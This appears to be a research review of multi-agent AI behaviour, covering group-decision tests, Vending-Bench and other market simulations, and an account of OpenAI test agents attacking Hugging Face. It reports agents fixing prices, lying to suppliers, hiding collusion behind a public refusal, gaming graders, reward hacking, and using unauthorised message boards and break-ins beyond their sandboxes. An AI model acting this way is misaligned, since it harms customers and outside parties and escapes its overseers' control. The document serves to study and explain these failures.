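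When agents don't depend on one another's work, a group's score may mostly reflect how skilled each member is. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing notes on a forum. A group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, and a group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41. In the core parts of the code, Mythos Preview agents that worked separately found roughly as many flaws as the Mythos Preview group, relative to the amount of text they generated. The forum seems to have added little there, so the gap between the two models is probably due more to skill at finding flaws than to cooperation.

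### Whom to believe

Agents in a group also have to decide whose reports to trust. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better.

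Another test used "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists also use to study human groups. Four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring and investment. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have been enough to show the other option was better. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of them, and groups of other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

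If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would pick the better option about 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). So if a tie counts as a failure, most of these models did about as badly as coin tosses, or worse, on a decision that one agent with the facts could make almost perfectly. This is the study's clearest case of agents that are capable alone failing as a group, and changing the model still fixed most of it. A harness that made every agent list its facts before the discussion might do as well with an older model.

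Anthropic points out that the two tests expose opposite mistakes. An agent that trusted everybody less would resist the lying scout, but it would also dismiss the one colleague who knew something decisive. The company therefore doubts that making agents more or less trusting can solve both problems, and it looks to human institutions instead. Courts discount testimony from anyone with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness. Markets combine information scattered among many people, and the risk of losing a good reputation discourages manipulation. These institutions change what people gain by misleading others and catch some of the resulting mistakes, though they don't make anybody a better judge of truth. Agents have nothing equivalent, because they enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

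This is a good argument for building such institutions, but it doesn't show that training can't do part of their work. Mythos 5 seems to have been better than the other models at telling when trust was deserved, since simply being more trusting or more suspicious can't explain why it did well on both tests. But both tests were fairly easy in one respect, because the scouts' lies contradicted honest reports and nobody in the hidden-profile groups had a reason to lie. Courts and reputations matter most when somebody has a reason to lie and even a careful listener can't find a contradiction.

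### Collusion and crowding

Anthropic doesn't compare models for two of its more alarming results, so those results can't show whether different training would help. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers should undercut one another until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed minimum prices by the third round. One pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

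In the other experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Such a program makes sense for an agent whose rivals send requests less often, but it is useless once every agent runs one.

Copies of one model are especially prone to crowding because they tend to have the same idea at the same time. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, the agents all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other simultaneously. Training some of the agents differently might help even if no version was better than the rest, because they would no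 longer all make the same mistake at once. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than these did, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but says its success would depend partly on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

### The vending machine business

Vending-Bench comes closer to a test in which a developer changes one part of training. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built the simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, sets prices and deals with complaints. It is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, a multi-agent version, competing models run machines at the same location, and Futurism reports that this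 leads to price wars.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in these simulations the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The instructions partly encourage this behavior. GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels, but it quoted real prices to its suppliers, refunded its customers and earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, so the instructions alone don't explain the lies.

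Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no deception or power-seeking by the new model, but it still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, so Anderson's claim that the behaviours disappeared is only partly true. Anthropic's statement also concerns Vending-Bench 2, the version with a single business, so it may not apply to the cartels, which involve several businesses.

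One Opus 4.8 agent considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. Opus 4.8 agents also often threatened a price war against rivals that charged less than the agreed price. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, Andon Labs thought it usually feared the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that refuses because it fears the consequences behaves well only while it expects to be caught.

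Removing the training also seems to have made the model much worse at business.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to suppliers or customers | Found | None found |
| Price-fixing | Found | Found, but less often |
| Final balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as the ones Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes both weaknesses to the missing training and says it is looking for a way to teach business skills without the dishonesty.

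Some of the losses probably have another cause. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 generated about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so the simulation had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model was forgetting things, which would explain why it did better with less reasoning, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The two models also differ in more than the training in question, so comparing them doesn't isolate that training's effect. Still, Anthropic can examine its own training in a way that outsiders can't, and it had little reason to blame itself without evidence. Its finding is good evidence that the training was one cause of the lying, but weaker evidence that it was a cause of the cartels, which continued without it.

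### The behaviour comes back

The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, another Claude model, returned to tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. In the Arena, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

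Fable 5 recognised the rule it was breaking. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it under the name of market stabilisation. In one case it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match the competitors' prices.

Opus 5 did something similar. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed dividing up products and setting minimum prices. It also invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

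These relapses would be valuable evidence if we knew that Anthropic had put the business training back. Anthropic had said it was working on new business training, but that doesn't show that either model received it. General training to finish difficult tasks could also have caused the relapses. They do count against the idea that each new generation of models will behave better with other agents than the last.

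### Separating skill from disposition

Newer models usually differ in both skill and disposition, so these comparisons don't show directly which of the two mattered. Anthropic thinks that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated their fights because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals, which suggests a lack of skill. But the Opus 4.6 agent that planned to disguise its Rust program had worked out what the TypeScript agent's script was looking for. It understood its rival well enough to fool it, and could presumably have messaged its rival instead. Such an agent seems to lack the disposition to use what it understands for anything except winning.

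The hidden-profile results seem to depend more on skill. No agent gained anything by withholding its facts, and the groups did better as the models became more intelligent. But an agent also had to be willing to press its point after the others had agreed, which even some intelligent people find hard.

Vending-Bench shows that skill and good behaviour can also move in opposite directions. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but worse at business. Fable 5 could explain what was wrong with a cartel and formed one anyway. This suggests that good behaviour doesn't come automatically with greater ability, and Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the fights on the server.

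Newer models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Opus 4.8 could tell real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own checks suggest that this awareness has only modest effects on behaviour. It could make a model behave better or worse in a business simulation than in a real company. Andon Labs saw Opus 4.8 excuse price-fixing on the grounds that the simulation permitted it, but the model also turned down a cartel because it was "probably against the rules".

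### Goals that pull against each other

Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models to work in groups. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, in which several agents look into a question in parallel. It outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test but used 3.75 times as much text. At the time, engineers wrote each agent's role into its prompt by hand. Epoch AI expected that models would instead learn through training how many helpers to start, how to divide the work among them and how to settle their conflicts.

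Anderson argues that every way of training agents together has its own hazards. If a developer rewards agents for the success of the whole group, they may learn to defer to the group even when it is doing something wrong. OpenAI believes that such training contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that have to save words may also develop a shorthand that people can't follow. If the developer instead rewards each agent for its own contribution, an agent can gain by claiming credit for others' work, or by hiding its own so that nobody can copy it. Training agents to compete may teach them to exploit their rivals, and may make them hold to their goals so firmly that people have trouble correcting them.

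Reducing one of these hazards can increase another. An agent that ignored its peers would be harder to draw into an attack, but it would be useless in a hidden-profile group. An agent that broke truces could easily exploit one that always kept them. Training may be able to avoid both problems, since Mythos 5 could be sceptical of a liar and receptive to a colleague, and GPT-5.5 made money without lying to its suppliers. But a developer has to test for all of these hazards at once to know whether it has succeeded. Anderson notes that, apart from some basic tests of ability in Opus 5's system card, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent test in any developer's system card.

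The removal of Opus 4.7's business training also illustrates the problem outside the simulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model got somewhat worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. He thinks this is likely a result of removing the training. Anthropic confirms the weakness but says its safeguards, which include protections outside the model, close the gap in practice. If both are right, the company gave up some resistance to attackers to get a more honest model and made up for the loss partly through enforcement.

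### Agents that somebody else trained

The Mythos 5 agents that made peace on the server were dealing with copies of themselves, so each faced opponents as ready to apologise as it was. We therefore can't tell from the 98% figure what a Mythos 5 agent would do if a rival from another developer kept killing its programs, or accepted a truce and then broke it.

TechRepublic reports that in Andon Labs' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi. OpenAI and Moonshot can train their agents to be more wary of Claude, but only Anthropic can train Claude to keep truces. Epoch AI also regarded agents from different developers with competing interests as a much more complicated case than agents from a single provider.

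A developer could respond by training its agents against many kinds of opponent, including dishonest ones, so that they learn to protect themselves without becoming dishonest. Opus 4.7's training against adversarial agents shared part of that aim, but Anthropic removed that training because it had helped make the model dishonest.

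## Do the failures disappear when rules are enforced on the same models?

The tests of Claude models compared different models under the same rules. To measure the effect of enforcement, researchers have to keep the models the same and change how the rules are enforced. Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that norms need penalties, did this in January 2026 with agents acting as firms in a simulated market. Some agents only read a rule against collusion, while others lost money when they broke one.

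### Two firms and two products

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. Suppose two firms can each make products A and B. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while firm 2 can make A for $50 and B for $40. Each product sells for $100 minus $1 for every unit of it that the two firms make in total.

If the firms compete, each makes about 23 units of the product that costs it less to make and 13 of the other. At this Nash equilibrium, both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $722 a round.

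The firms can do better by dividing the market. If each makes 30 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both products sell for $70 and each firm earns $900. But firm 1 could then earn another $100 by also selling 10 units of B, which would cost firm 2 $300. If both firms did this, each would earn only $700. So the firms face a social dilemma, though here their customers are better off if the firms fail to solve it.

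Pierucci and colleagues based their experiment on one from 2024, in which language models divided a market like this without being told to and without exchanging messages.

### How the governance graph works

Pierucci and colleagues enforce rules through what they call a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the events that move a firm from one to another. Two ordinary programs apply it, so no language model decides who gets a penalty. One, the Oracle, checks the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, a firm concentrating on one product, or both firms changing their output in step. The other, the Controller, imposes any penalty the file prescribes and records it in a permanent log.

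After a warning, fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two rounds of improvement earn a firm a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one step.

In the example, dividing the market earns each firm $178 a round more than competing. The smallest fine on a profit of $900 is $315, so collusion stops being profitable if the firms are fined in more than about 56% of the rounds in which they collude. At the highest fine rate, fining them in one round in five is enough.

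### A written rule and an enforced one

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and mentioned no rules. In the second, the prompt also banned collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that someone might monitor the agents' decisions. In the third, the governance graph was in force, and each agent received a notice every round about its standing.

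Pierucci and colleagues tested three models against copies of themselves and against each other. In each condition, they ran each of the six line-ups 15 times, for a total of 90 runs. They scored each run from 0 to 4 (most severe) by comparing two measures with the competitive outcome: how concentrated each product's sales were and how specialised each firm was. Complete division of the market in the example would score 4.

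| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written rule | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

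The written rule made almost no difference to the average score. Enforcement lowered it by 1.28 compared with no rules and by 1.20 compared with the written rule. Both differences are more than 1.2 times the typical spread between runs (Cohen's *d* of 1.28 and 1.21), and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Half of the runs without rules reached the most severe level, compared with 44% of those with a written rule and 6% of those with enforcement.

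Enforcement helped in all six line-ups, and the choice of model mattered much less than the rules did. The governance explanation predicts both results.

The most informative comparison is between the written and the enforced rule. Both conditions used the same models and market. Agents in both were told that dividing the market was wrong, so ignorance of the rule can't explain why those with only a written rule kept doing it. If agents ignore a rule until breaking it carries a penalty, that is good evidence that norms need penalties to work.

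The failure of the written rule is weaker evidence against training, because a paragraph in a prompt is a poor substitute for training. None of the models had been specially trained to avoid collusion, so this failure doesn't show that such training would fail. The prompt was also somewhat contradictory, because it instructed agents to maximise profit but banned some of the most profitable ways of doing so.

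The agents still misbehaved at first when rules were enforced. In 81 of the 90 runs, the Controller took action against at least one firm, and it imposed 427 fines in total. The first penalty usually took effect around the fifth round. The agents seem to have still been inclined to divide the market, and mostly changed course after the fines made it expensive.

### What else changed

Besides fines, firms in the enforced condition received notices with advice to "diversify across commodities", a count of their rounds of good behaviour and their rival's standing. The written rule stayed the same throughout, and agents got no feedback on whether they were breaking it. That feedback could matter a lot, because even a competitive firm makes more of its cheaper product, and it is hard to tell sensible specialisation from market division. None of the three conditions had the notices without the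 fines, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fines.

Pierucci and colleagues also tried several penalty schemes before choosing one that reduced severe collusion. They then collected fresh runs for the final results, so they didn't evaluate the scheme on the same runs they used to choose it. But they used a single fixed text for the written rule, so the experiment compares a carefully chosen enforcement scheme with a prompt that might have been improved.

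The Oracle and the final score also both rely on concentration and specialisation, so they can miss firms that keep prices high without dividing the market. Suppose each firm in the example makes 19 units of its cheaper product and 11 of the other. Each product still sells for $70, the same price as when the firms divide the market completely, and each firm earns $790, which is still $68 more than under competition. But the firms' shares of each product are almost the same as under competition, so the run would score 0. The firms' combined profits were 16% lower with enforcement than without rules, which suggests that they didn't usually keep prices high this way, though the fines explain some of the fall.

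High scores also don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how firms would react to each other, which their prices alone can't show. It proposes copying a running market, forcing one agent to deviate from the suspected collusion for one period, and comparing how its rival behaves there and in the untouched copy. If the rival retaliates enough to make the deviation unprofitable, the firms are enforcing a cartel.

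Without such a test, we cannot rule out that some agents in the Cournot market were unskilled rather than collusive. An agent that makes only its cheaper product may never have noticed that it could profit from the other one too. In that case, telling it to diversify would have been useful business advice, and the fines might have been unnecessary.

Enforcement was also easy because there were only two firms, the Oracle could see everything they produced, and the agents couldn't message each other. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and they want tests with more firms that can communicate. Banning communication wouldn't be a good substitute for monitoring the market, since the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game kept matching prices after losing their private channel.

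### When a written rule is enough

A plain instruction worked much better in another simulated market, where firms chose prices instead of quantities. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices fell to about $1.03–$1.05 when the prompt told agents to avoid collusion but didn't explain how. These prices were close to the cost of production and below what ordinary competition would have produced, so the agents gave up more profit than avoiding collusion required.

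The two results may differ because the rule was easier to follow when agents chose prices. An agent can avoid keeping prices high by lowering its own, but an agent that chooses quantities has to work out how much of each product a competitive firm would make. Differences between the models are probably another reason. Within the Cournot experiment, the written rule seemed to help Grok-4 Fast and make GPT-5 Mini worse, although each figure comes from 15 runs, so either change could be chance.

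So the claim that written rules don't bind agents is too broad. But a governance gap between organisations would remain, because a company that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator would have trouble checking that it had.

### The same scheme in a barter market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the governance graph to a market without money. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a partner's goods and fail to deliver its own. Ng and Shen told the agents in the prompt that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own benefit. After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding programs that always cheated, and there were 16 by the end.

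They compared eight arrangements over 200 rounds. The figures are the average benefit to an honest agent, added up over all the rounds.

| Arrangement | Benefit |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator can carry out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance graph with warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breaking them | 1,130 |
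| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A complaints court that charges a fee | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish one another | 685 |

The governance graph improved the result by less than 7%. In the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived, it made no difference. In the last 50 rounds, it produced a benefit of 319, compared with 283 for messages alone. It seems to have protected honest agents from the cheats but done little for honest agents trading among themselves. These are single runs, so small differences may mean nothing.

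The mediator worked best, without using penalties. When both agents handed a trade over to it, the software delivered both sets of goods, so neither could cheat. Contracts relied on a penalty, and agents still broke 21% of those that came due. Ng and Shen also blame the amount of negotiation that contracts required. This may explain why contracts did worse here than in CoopEval, an earlier set of simpler games in which contracts and mediators both worked well.

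The two arrangements at the bottom of the table, which required agents to pay for enforcement themselves, did worse than having no mechanism.

### Sanctions in public-goods games

Economists have long used public-goods games to study who pays for enforcement. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and everyone gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. In experiments with people, contributions usually decline over time, but players often keep them up if they can pay to punish free riders.

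*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave each of seven copies of a model 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Every round, agents chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split them equally among its members, so if all seven agents were in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away.

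Llama-3.3-70B agents chose the group with sanctions almost every time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. Agents running on o1-mini, a reasoning model, chose it only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. One of them wrote that it contributed nothing because its group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation", although it could have joined the group with sanctions.

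Overall, the reasoning models contributed less than the others. But two of the reasoning models had only one run each, and all of these models are now old, so this may not be true of current models.

The same institution seems to have worked for some models and failed for others, which would be an interaction effect. But every main run offered the group with sanctions, so Llama agents might have been just as generous without it, and o1-mini agents just as selfish. There is some reason to suspect this, since GPT-4o agents contributed 13.7 tokens on average without using punishments, while o3-mini agents at medium reasoning always joined the group with sanctions and contributed only 11.1.

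*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared groups with and without punishment. Punishment slightly reduced contributions and did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, even though the sanctions are meant for those that contribute less. The agents showed little sign of retaliating.

Small changes to the prompt can also greatly change results in such games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in several games that economists use to study people. Swapping the order of two actions in the prompt reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In the public-goods game, eight of eleven models started by contributing about as much as people do, but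 none matched people's contributions by the end.

Punishment by other agents did badly both here and in the barter market, but these results concern only enforcement by the agents themselves. The Oracle in the Cournot market applied fixed thresholds and didn't need a generous or sensible agent to pay for a fine. When agents have to enforce the rules, the outcome depends on their dispositions and skill, so better training might make the sanctions work.

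### Rearranging the agents

Changing how agents work together isn't necessarily enforcement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) varied only how agents coordinated, keeping the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, shared parts of the prompts and length limit on each reply. In one arrangement, the agents answered separately and software combined their answers. In others, they debated, worked in a chain, took assignments from a central planner, or kept revising until they nearly agreed.

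The study measured forecast accuracy on 100 questions from a prediction market, which is a measure of task performance, not safety. The chain of agents had the lowest error score (0.153), and the agents that had to agree had the highest (0.181). Always answering 50% would score 0.25. None of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant in the main test. The central planner was about as accurate as the agents working separately but cost roughly three times as much.

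The study's method would be useful for testing enforcement because it separates the effect of coordination from the effect of giving agents better tools or more information. But none of its arrangements penalised agents or blocked harmful actions, so its mostly null results are not evidence that enforcement makes agents safer or that it fails.

### Changing the model and the rules together

A few experiments vary both the model and the rules. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) gave agents government jobs under different authority structures and scored rule-breaking and abuse with a model-independent rubric. Excluding models already at the end of the scale, the structure affected corruption more than the choice of model did. But particular combinations of model and structure also differed widely, which suggests that some structures suit some models better than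 others.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to the experiment with four versions of the server job because it applied the same penalty to three models. Two agents check each other's code. An agent may accept its partner's work only if it has received the complete record of the partner's checks. But the records are at least 2,000 characters long and messages can't exceed 200, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting everything. An agent that accepts sound work earns 10 points. Pairs of agents soon began accepting each other's work anyway, which Cahyono counts as collusion.

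After this happened, he saved each pair's history and resumed it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting unverified work, based on 15 pairs per model.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A 10-point penalty without an explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

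The penalty with a message reduced collusion by 64 percentage points in GPT-6-Luna but by only 18 and 14 in the other two models. The interaction between model and penalty is much clearer here than in the public-goods game, because each model also had runs without the penalty. An engineer who tested the penalty only on GPT-6-Luna would badly overestimate how well it worked on the other two.

The message also seems to have mattered more than the lost points, since the penalty had no significant effect on any of the models without it. Some of the effect credited to the fines in the Cournot market may likewise have come from the notices. However, Cahyono's penalty was rather weak. It appears only to have cancelled the 10 points for correctly accepting sound work, so an agent that trusted its partner had little to lose.

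Removing the specification fault worked for all three models. When the agents could send complete records, they rejected faulty work in 133 of 135 cases, without a penalty. Earlier tests had given them an impossible rule and a reward for ignoring it, so it is hard to blame either missing enforcement or bad training for everything that followed.

These experiments compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides how they were trained to treat other agents. No published experiment seems to have trained the same model in two ways and then tested both versions with and without enforcement. There is some theoretical reason to expect that both training and enforcement would matter. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism can completely close the gap between what self-interested agents do and what is best for the group.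 Agents that also care about the group can close it, although Huang and colleagues used a prompt, not training, to make the agents care.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies by training agents on the warnings and fines that the governance graph records. To see whether the training had worked, they would have to turn off the fines and check whether the agents still competed.

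## What caused the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Nobody set up the attack as an experiment, so every suspected cause was present at once. OpenAI had left gaps in its controls, its training had rewarded bad habits, and some of the tasks it gave the agents were probably impossible.

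### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and intends most of the agents to work alone. But many sandboxes could reach the same store of software packages, where agents began leaving notes for one another. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon add notes of their own. |
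| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and the message board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents taking a security test and let the test continue. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the message board, and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
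| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and run code on 41 of its servers. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it. |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests and connects its own agents to the attack. |

METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research jointly investigated the busiest week, from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests how well models can find and exploit security weaknesses. About 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents used the new message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

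OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July, probably because some outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

In an ExploitGym task, an agent is supposed to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, by using a particular weakness in a program. Agents on the message board soon worked out the flags without using the weakness. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on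 the search for solutions.

The agents' behavior is a problem for the idea that penalties make agents behave well whatever their dispositions. They expected the grader to disqualify agents that cheated, and they responded by trying to fool it. The penalty they expected was also too weak to deter them, because an agent with an impossible task would fail anyway and disqualification would leave it no worse off. Stopping would have been the better choice only if cheating had been punished more heavily than failing, or if agents could have been rewarded for reporting that a task was broken.

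### Gaps in the controls

The agents set up the first message board using credentials that OpenAI had given all of them to install software, so they didn't have to break into anything. OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately, but nothing inside the store enforced this norm or penalized agents for breaking it.

OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test. It turned off its usual classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do at full strength. That is reasonable, since testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But the agents also ran without the usual system prompt and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI didn't run the monitors that read models' chains of thought either, although *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026)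 reports that the company was already using them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. Merely reading the agents' reasoning wouldn't have lowered their scores, so the purpose of the test doesn't justify leaving these monitors off.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, rightly said in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that it was "a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". He also said that the AI had followed specific instructions in its prompt, but METR later found nearly the opposite. The agents had been told to use only the intended weakness, and that any other approach would fail. They discussed this rule extensively and put enormous effort into getting around it.

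OpenAI's staff missed several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board a month before the alert on 27 June. The monitoring tool worked, but OpenAI had no rule requiring anyone to stop a run when it detected trouble. The responders correctly traced the activity to agents that were using the store to communicate and to move through the network, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. When the store crashed a week later, the leaders handling the problem didn't grasp how significant the message board was.

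The two companies also lacked a good arrangement for sharing evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. For three more days, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. A better arrangement couldn't have prevented the break-in, which had ended by 17 July, but it might have shortened what followed. On 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets.

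OpenAI tightened its controls once before the attack, on 5 and 6 July. It removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator access, and rebuilt the store. The agents restarted on 7 July and were leaving notes again within a day, as the training explanation predicts.

But the July repair was a poor test of enforcement. It dealt mainly with administrator access, and agents could still write to the store with the minimal permissions they needed to install software. The repair failed because it was narrow, so its failure doesn't show that no repair of this kind could have worked.

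### What the agents had learned

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. To find their origins, it used AI monitors to review millions of training and test runs.

In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, briefly considered whether that was allowed, then copied it and received a reward. By rewarding such behavior, OpenAI was unintentionally training the model to cheat.

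The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same during training, but serious cases, such as passing data to agents working on other tasks, rose sharply. OpenAI deliberately trains its models to start subagents, helpers that each take on part of a task, and to exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models learned from this training that working with other agents is useful, and applied that lesson where they didn't have the tool.

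That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't reported testing it by training a copy of the model without the collaboration tool to see whether the notes disappear. The flat overall rate is also slightly puzzling, because if the training run had been teaching agents to look for one another, we might expect them to communicate more often as well as more seriously. They may have picked up the habit earlier in training, and this run may mainly have taught them to use it better. Agents also become more capable during training, so some of the rise in both cheating and serious communication may reflect greater skill.

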